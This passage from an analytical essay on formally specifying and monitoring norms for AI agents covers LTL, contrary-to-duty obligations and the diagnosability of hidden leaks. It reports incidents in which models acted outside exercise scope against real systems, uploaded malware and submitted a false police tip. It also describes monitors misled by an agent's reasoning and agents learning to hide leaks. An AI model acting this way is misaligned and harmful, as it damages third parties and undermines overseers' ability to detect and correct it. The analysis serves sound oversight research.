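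Detection depends on some facts much more than others. Removing one frequently used outside contact reduced detection by 23.3 percentage points, and removing the labels that distinguish internal from external people and documents reduced it to 40%. These tests only deleted facts, but a real company database will also contain wrong ones, such as a record that still lists a lawyer as active after they left last month.

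The result also supports only part of the claim that context is just more propositions. The facts involved are mostly roles, restrictions and dates, which company databases can store. The result provides little evidence about whether Sentinel could tell why a user wants to send a file or whether a patient understood what she agreed to.

Sentinel missed 37 violations even with every fact available. Wu and Gong attribute 24 of these to borderline situations that its rules didn't cover and 13 to unexpected actions by the models in cases designed to be safe. In ten of the 37, Sentinel asked for clarification, so a person might still have stopped the action. Wu and Gong designed the cases, the world model and the rules themselves, yet they couldn't list every relevant circumstance in a small artificial company, so the owners of a real one probably can't either.

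### Language models as judges of context

A company could ask a language model to evaluate the predicates that a program can't. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of its cybersecurity incidents provides evidence on one such predicate, whether a system is real or simulated. The models' instructions had in effect set "simulated" to true for the whole run, but it became false when the models reached outside systems.

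One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, could often recognise evidence of real systems when it saw that evidence in isolation. Anthropic showed other copies of the model each tool result from the incident without the rest of the run, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified such evidence at only about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of the simulation at 72%, and didn't address the question at 27%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the copies were asked whether the results were real. But the original model often addressed the question without being asked, and usually chose the simulation.

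The error could also spread from the agent to a monitor. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated, but they caught the other incidents tested. New monitors that can block actions during a run reliably detected the behaviour.

A judge may therefore do better if it sees the evidence without the agent's argument for proceeding, which may mislead it. But it still needs to see the relevant events. In the calendar experiment by Pandey and colleagues, most models missed a leak when they judged one step at a time and caught it when they could compare two runs.

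An agent may also need to get more than one predicate right. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but it was wrong about authorisation. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target.

An agent may also fail to act on a correct label. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run from a point shortly before its most harmful plan and added evidence that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model said they might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the target was on the live internet stopped the model from following its original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

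For a security exercise, the company can avoid this judgment by specifying which systems are in scope, which none of the instructions in the four incidents did. A gate outside the model could hold a list of permitted addresses and treat every other address as real. The predicate would then be an exact check against the list, and its value wouldn't depend on how the model classified the target. The exercise should still run on an isolated network, in case the list is wrong.

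Testing whether newer models make the same mistake is difficult. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. A safe test of this predicate has to be a simulation, so it can't easily show how often a model would wrongly call a real system simulated.

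### Exceptions to exceptions

If the owners add an emergency exception to R1, they may also want to forbid payments to any account that the bank has flagged for fraud, unless the bank has withdrawn the flag. Paying the plumber would then be allowed in an emergency, forbidden if the bank has flagged the plumber's account, and allowed again if the bank has withdrawn the flag.

| Facts so far | Verdict |
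|---|---|
| The plumber isn't approved | Forbidden |
| A pipe has burst | Allowed |
| The bank has flagged the plumber's account | Forbidden |
| The bank has withdrawn the flag | Allowed |

A monitor that lacks a relevant fact can therefore block a permitted action or allow a forbidden one. If it has no record of the burst pipe, it blocks a necessary repair. If it has a record of the pipe but not of the flag, it may let the agent pay a fraudster.

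In LTL, requiring a second formula as well as the first can only forbid more runs. Wu and Gong point to the same property of Sentinel's rules as an advantage, since a new rule can never weaken an old one. But this also means that nobody can add an exception as a new rule. Somebody has to edit the prohibition itself, which grows from

G(unapproved → ¬pay)

to

G((unapproved ∧ ¬emergency) → ¬pay)

and then to

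G((unapproved ∧ (¬emergency ∨ (flagged ∧ ¬withdrawn))) → ¬pay)

*Thou Shalt is not You Will* (Governatori, 2014) describes this kind of editing as a way to let one norm override another. Defeasible logics instead keep the rules separate and rank them, so that a stronger rule can defeat a weaker one. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), one rule requires an action in a certain situation and another forbids it. If the first rule has priority, the agent must take the action.

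Someone still has to choose the priorities, and a fixed ranking may be too simple. The owners might let an emergency outweigh a missing approval for a $300 repair but not for a $30,000 one. They can split the emergency rule by amount, but then they are listing more circumstances again. Contextual integrity's formula has a built-in ranking. A message that violates a negative norm is blocked even if a positive norm would permit it, so any exception to a negative norm has to be written into that norm.

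### Duties after a violation

A prohibition such as "never leak customer records", written G ¬leak, is permanently false after the first leak. Suppose the agent emails the customer database to the wrong address. It could then report the mistake, hide it or send the database to ten more people, and the formula would be false in every case. The formula therefore can't guide the agent's next action, even though that action may matter most.

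Duties that apply after a violation are called contrary-to-duty obligations. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) gives a standard example about a person:

1. The person ought not to steal.
2. The person steals.
3. If the person steals, they ought to be punished.
4. If the person doesn't steal, they ought not to be punished.

These sentences make sense together in English, but translating the first as "the person never steals" makes it contradict the second. Governatori points out a related mistake, a rule of the form "if p never happens and p happens now, then do q". Its condition can't be true, so the rule never applies.

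The owners can avoid both problems by making the new duty depend on the event. With time measured in hours, they could add

G(leak → F[0,24] report)

and monitor it separately from G ¬leak. After a leak, the prohibition is already broken, but the agent can still keep or break the duty to report.

Governatori argues that LTL is nevertheless unsuitable for real norms, using an invented privacy law:

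- Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before looking at it excuses the collection.
- Nobody may collect medical information unless they have permission to collect personal information.

Suppose an organisation without a court order collects both personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses collecting the personal information, but the organisation never had permission to collect it, so collecting the medical information was still illegal. Governatori's LTL translation accepts this run. It represents "the organisation may collect personal information" as "the organisation will eventually collect it", so an illegal collection has the same effect as permission.

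Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in this translation and not in LTL. They write one formula for each possible status of a run. With shorter names for the events, and after a small simplification of the first formula, these are:

| Status | Formula |
|---|---|
| Fully compliant | G(order ∨ (¬personal ∧ ¬medical)) |
| Violation made good | F(¬order ∧ personal) ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroyed) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical) |
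| Violation | F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroyed))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of the three. The organisation in the example collected medical information without an order, so its run falls in the last row.

Alechina and colleagues are right that LTL can classify these runs. But LTL has no operators for permissions and excuses, so someone had to work out how they interact before writing the formulas. The formulas also simplify the law. For example, "eventually destroyed" is satisfied if the information is destroyed after ten years, even if someone has read it by then. Alechina and colleagues suggest "not read until destroyed" instead, and note that a real law would set a deadline.

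Duties that arise after a violation are also difficult to teach through rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* suggests penalties that depend on how much of a set of norms the agent violates, but leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases without further help.

An agent can learn to hide its mistakes if the penalties are poorly chosen. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a reported leak and 150 points for an unreported leak that the monitor detects. If the monitor detects 30% of unreported leaks, the average penalty for not reporting is 45 points, so the agent does better by not reporting. The designers can reverse this by raising the detection rate above two thirds or by lowering the penalty for a reported leak below 45 points, but the lower penalty also weakens the agent's reason to avoid leaks.

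An agent that rarely breaks a rule will also get little practice at what to do afterwards. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a way to check duties that apply after a violation. For example, an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full and, if it fails, ought to make sure that somebody places an order next. In an experiment with a different duty, the researchers forced the agent into a violation and checked whether the follow-up obligation held from that point. The payment agent's owners could likewise start test runs just after a simulated leak and count how often the agent reports it.

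## Forbidden consequences the agent never observes

An agent can report a leak only if it finds out about it. But a file may leak from somebody else's computer months after the agent sent it, and the agent may never receive anything that reveals the leak.

Suppose the owners let the payment agent send customer invoices to the company's law firm, which they don't count as an outsider under R3. Here are two possible runs.

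| Date | Run A | Run B | Can the agent observe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The agent sends the invoices to the law firm | The same | Yes |
| 3 March | The firm's mail server accepts the message | The same | Yes |
| 10 May | A paralegal files the invoices | A paralegal forwards the invoices to a journalist | No |
| Rest of the year | The agent pays suppliers as usual | The same | Yes |
| Verdict on R3 | Kept | Broken | |

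The agent takes the same actions and receives the same observations in both runs, so no formula over the observation stream can allow run A and forbid run B. R3 is therefore not posable over that stream. Adding sums, variables or unlimited memory doesn't help, because the monitor still gets the same input in both runs. R3 as written concerns where the records end up, even if the owners blame the paralegal instead of the agent.

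Harm can also occur after the run has ended. For example, the agent might save a file in a private folder that a software update makes public the following year. In other cases, the harm can come through another agent. If the payment agent gives the invoices to the company's scheduling agent, which attaches them to a meeting invitation, the payment agent's log contains only a permitted transfer. The company can catch this leak by combining the two agents' logs, but it usually can't do this if the receiving agent belongs to a law firm.

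How much harm an action causes may depend on what strangers do afterward. Android Authority reports that malware uploaded by a Claude model during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests ran on 15 systems before its removal. The model's action would have been the same if nobody had downloaded the file.

### When a hidden event leaves evidence

Some hidden events leave evidence that reaches the observer later. Bollig uses the knowledge operator K to define when an observer is certain to find out. For a hidden event e and an observer a, the condition is

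G(e → F K_a P e)

An event e is diagnosable for an observer a if, whenever e happens, a knows immediately or at some later step that e has happened. As in KLTL, a knows something if it is true in every possible run that has looked the same to a so far. The observer remembers everything it has received and counts the steps.

Bollig illustrates the condition with four small systems. The observer can see the signals p and r but not the error e. In a run without an error, p appears at every step forever. In the law firm's case, each step is a day, p is a routine status message from the firm's document system, r is an alert, and e is the leak.

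| System | A run with a leak | What the company receives | When it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alert | p … p, {p, e}, p, r, r … | p … p, p, p, r, r … | Two days later |
| No trace | p … p, {p, e}, p, p … | p forever | Never |
| Missing message | p … p, {e}, p, p … | p … p, nothing, p, p … | The same day |
| Late alert | p … p, {p, e}, p … p, r, r … | p … p, r, r … | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

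These could arise as follows:

- Prompt alert: the firm's software detects that someone has forwarded a client's file, and it alerts the company two days later.
- No trace: the paralegal prints the invoices and hands them over in a café, while the status messages continue as usual.
- Missing message: copying the file takes the document system offline, so that day's status message never arrives.
- Late alert: the journalist is certain to publish the invoices, but may do so next week or in ten years.

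The missing message counts as evidence only if the monitor tracks time. ContrAgent would not detect it, because every position in its trace is one of the agent's own actions.

A stricter condition, G(e → X^D K_a P e), requires the observer to know about e within a fixed number of steps D. The prompt alert meets it with D = 2 and the missing message with D = 0. The late alert doesn't meet it for any D, because the journalist could always wait longer.

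The length of the delay matters for duties that follow a violation. Suppose the agent must report every leak within 24 hours and may not raise false alarms. It then has to know about each leak within 24 hours, so even the alert that arrives after two days is too late. The company also has to keep monitoring after the agent stops. If it closes the log on 31 December, it will miss an alert on 1 January about a leak on 30 December.

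Diagnosability can easily be lost when more runs are possible. If a network fault can also stop a status message, a missing message no longer proves that there was a leak. Suppose a leak happens on one day in 10,000 and the network drops a message on one day in 100. A missing message then indicates a leak only about 1% of the time. The late alert also depends on the journalist being certain to publish. If even one possible run has a leak after which the invoices never appear, leaks are no longer diagnosable, and the company could not rule out a leak however many years passed without publication.

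If a leak is diagnosable, "never leak" is posable over the company's observations, because a run with a leak cannot look the same forever as a run without one. But "never leak" can be posable even when a leak is not diagnosable. Suppose a leaked address list attracts junk mail forever, while an unleaked list attracts only a finite amount. The infinite record of incoming mail would distinguish the two cases, but after any finite number of messages the junk mail might still stop, so the company never knows that the list has leaked.

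Some events are supposed to stay hidden. Bollig calls an event opaque to an observer if the observer never knows it has happened. The lecture notes' example of an opaque secret has the same form as the "no trace" system. A law firm that hides all its internal activity to protect its clients therefore also hides its leaks from them. Many real leaks are probably neither diagnosable nor opaque, because a newspaper may publish what it receives but a private buyer usually keeps quiet.

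### Verdicts when information is missing

A monitor with an incomplete view can still give correct verdicts if it stays undecided whenever the missing information could change the verdict. In Bollig's framework, the monitor outputs "true" or "false" only if that verdict holds for every possible run that matches the observations. If the model of the system is correct, the actual run is one of these, so the verdict is correct too. Later observations can only rule out more runs, so they can't overturn it.

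The drawback is that the monitor decides fewer cases. For "never leak" in the "no trace" system, it outputs "?" forever, whether or not the firm has leaked anything. For a monitor that observes everything, "?" means that a violation may still come, but here it can also mean that one has already happened.

Ordinary LTL monitors can give wrong verdicts in this situation because they treat any proposition missing from a step as false. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste. One rule forbids the rover from returning to base for decontamination unless there is gamma radiation. Another formula is satisfied if the rover ever inspects a barrel, finds no cut and continues to the next one.

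In the sample trace, the rover inspects the first barrel, continues to the second and then heads for base, and no step has a label for radiation or a cut. An ordinary monitor reports that the rover broke the radiation rule and satisfied the inspection formula. But if the radiation sensor had failed and the camera image was unclear, neither verdict would be justified, and both should be "?".

Ferrando and Malvone replace each proposition with two, one for "known to be true" and one for "known to be false". If neither holds at a step, the original proposition's value is unknown at that step. Propositions the monitor can't tell apart, such as a cut and a rust stain, share one pair. For the payment agent, an ordinary monitor would report "no leak so far" as true in both run A and run B. A monitor that separates "unknown" from "false" would report it as unknown in both.

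This approach needs no list of possible runs, which is an advantage in an open world. But without one, the monitor can't infer an earlier leak from an alert, as Bollig's can. It can even leave obvious truths undecided. For example, "There was a leak or there was no leak" is always true, but its translated version isn't satisfied at a step where neither half is known.

Ferrando and Malvone also propose a "rational" monitor that can change what it observes during a run. For R3, such a monitor might request the law firm's access log before giving a verdict.

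### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had asked the model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of these pages described the killing and had a form for tips.

The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, but the website contained no description of the perpetrator.

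The agent's log and the police records each contained only part of what happened. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had passed it on.

| Fact | Could the agent's log show it? | Could the police records show it? |
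|---|---|---|
| Someone submitted a tip about this murder | Yes | Yes |
| The sender was an AI model in a test | Yes | Not from the tip's wording |
| The sighting was invented | Yes, because the model had seen only webpages | Not from the tip's wording |
| The tip had a spam mark | No | Yes |
| The tip never reached an investigator | No | Yes |

Anthropic could use the agent's log to check compliance with the rule "Never submit a false witness statement", but not with "Never send detectives on a false lead", because whether the tip reached a detective depended on events at the police department. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases it found as having "minimal real-world impact". The police records support that judgment for the false tip, but the agent's log alone could not.

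The spam mark probably prevented harm, but it also made the police less likely to notice the problem. If an investigator had read the tip and tried to contact the witness, the police might have discovered the problem before Anthropic did.

Most of the delay occurred because nobody had found the evidence that the model had submitted a false statement, not because events were hidden. That evidence was in the test logs from the start. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in the logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it. Anthropic notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

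Bollig's condition assumes an observer that reads every signal as it arrives and draws every valid conclusion. Companies with very large logs don't have such an observer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts that overlooked a set of runs with internet access, so the company didn't discover a January 2026 incident until August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe, but that finding doesn't cover milder cases such as the false tip.

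### Remedies for harm outside the log

The owners can forbid the actions that lead to harm, get more information from outside, delay irreversible steps, or predict what will happen.

| Remedy | What it overblocks | What it misses | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid the causes | Harmless actions of the same kind | Causes that nobody listed | The owners know which actions can lead to harm |
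| Add outside observers or receipts | Nothing by itself | Harm that produces no signal | The signals are honest and someone reads them |
| Delay irreversible steps | Urgent, legitimate actions | Harm that becomes visible only after release | Someone checks the action during the delay |
| Predict the effects | Safe actions with a high predicted risk | Harmful actions with a low predicted risk | The model knows how recipients behave |

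**Forbidding the causes** is the only one of the four that can guarantee R3 without trusting the recipients. But any recipient could pass a file on, so the agent could not send customer records to anyone. If the agent would otherwise send 1,000 files a year and recipients would leak two of them, the ban also stops 998 harmless transfers.

After the incidents it reported in October, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these" (quoted in Bot Mutiny). As long as it works, this broad ban prevents a model in those evaluations from sending a false tip to a real website, but also from looking up a train timetable.

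A narrower ban on submitting forms would have allowed some browsing but would also have blocked many search boxes, which are forms. The original instructions were narrower still and left the model to classify a false tip as "destructive" or not. As the owners try to forbid only harmful actions more precisely, they depend more on having listed the right ones.

The company can arrange to be alerted to leaks that would otherwise leave no trace. For example, it could require the law firm to share its access logs. An ordinary delivery receipt isn't enough, since it would be the same in run A and run B. A useful receipt has to cover what the recipient does afterwards, and a recipient who leaks files deliberately may not provide an honest one.

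The company could also add an invented customer with a unique, working email address to each recipient's file. If an unknown sender writes to one of these addresses, the company learns that a copy has probably leaked and whose copy it was. This requires no cooperation from the recipient, but it detects only leaks in which someone contacts the customers.

If no message arrives during such a check, that is only weak evidence that the file has not leaked. Suppose 1% of recipients leak their file, and 40% of those leaks result in a message to the invented customer within a year. After a year without a message, the chance that a given recipient has leaked the file falls only from 1% to about 0.6%.

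Signals from outside arrive after the harm has begun, so they mainly help limit further damage. If the agent sends the law firm one file a week and stops when it receives a two-day alert, it will send at most one more file after the first leak. If the alert comes late, the agent may send more.

Delaying an irreversible step can prevent harm when the missing information is already on its way. In the earlier example of an approval withdrawn by phone, the withdrawal reached the log a day later, so waiting a day and checking the log again would have stopped the payment.

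The delay has to last longer than it takes someone to notice the problem. Anthropic could have stopped the false tip with a one-day hold only if someone had reviewed it that day. Given how long the company took to find it, the hold would have had to last more than ten weeks.

Holding a file gives the company little evidence about whether the recipient will leak it, because the recipient can't leak what it hasn't received. The company could keep the transfer partly reversible by sharing a link that it can later disable, but the recipient can still copy the file while the link works. Delays can also do harm when time matters. A two-day hold would keep the plumber waiting while the burst pipe floods the office, and a similar hold on genuine police tips could make investigators miss a lead.

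**Predicting the effects.** Sentinel's world model predicts an action's effects inside a company. For R3, a model would also have to predict what the law firm's staff will do with the file. The owners could then forbid any transfer whose predicted leak probability is above, say, 1%. This rule is posable over the observation stream if the prediction uses only information from that stream. It gives the same verdict on the transfer in runs A and B, so it limits risk but doesn't distinguish the run that leaked from the one that didn't.

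The model is hard to calibrate because calibration requires outcomes the company doesn't observe. Suppose recipients leak 2% of files, but only a quarter of those leaks come to light. If the company counts every other file as safe, it will record a leak rate of 0.5%, and a model trained on that data will approve transfers that should have failed the 1% test.

Small risks add up over many files, so the owners need to limit the agent's total risk as well as the risk of each transfer. They also need a better estimate of the leak rate, which they could get by auditing a random sample of recipients, provided the audits can find leaks that haven't come to light.
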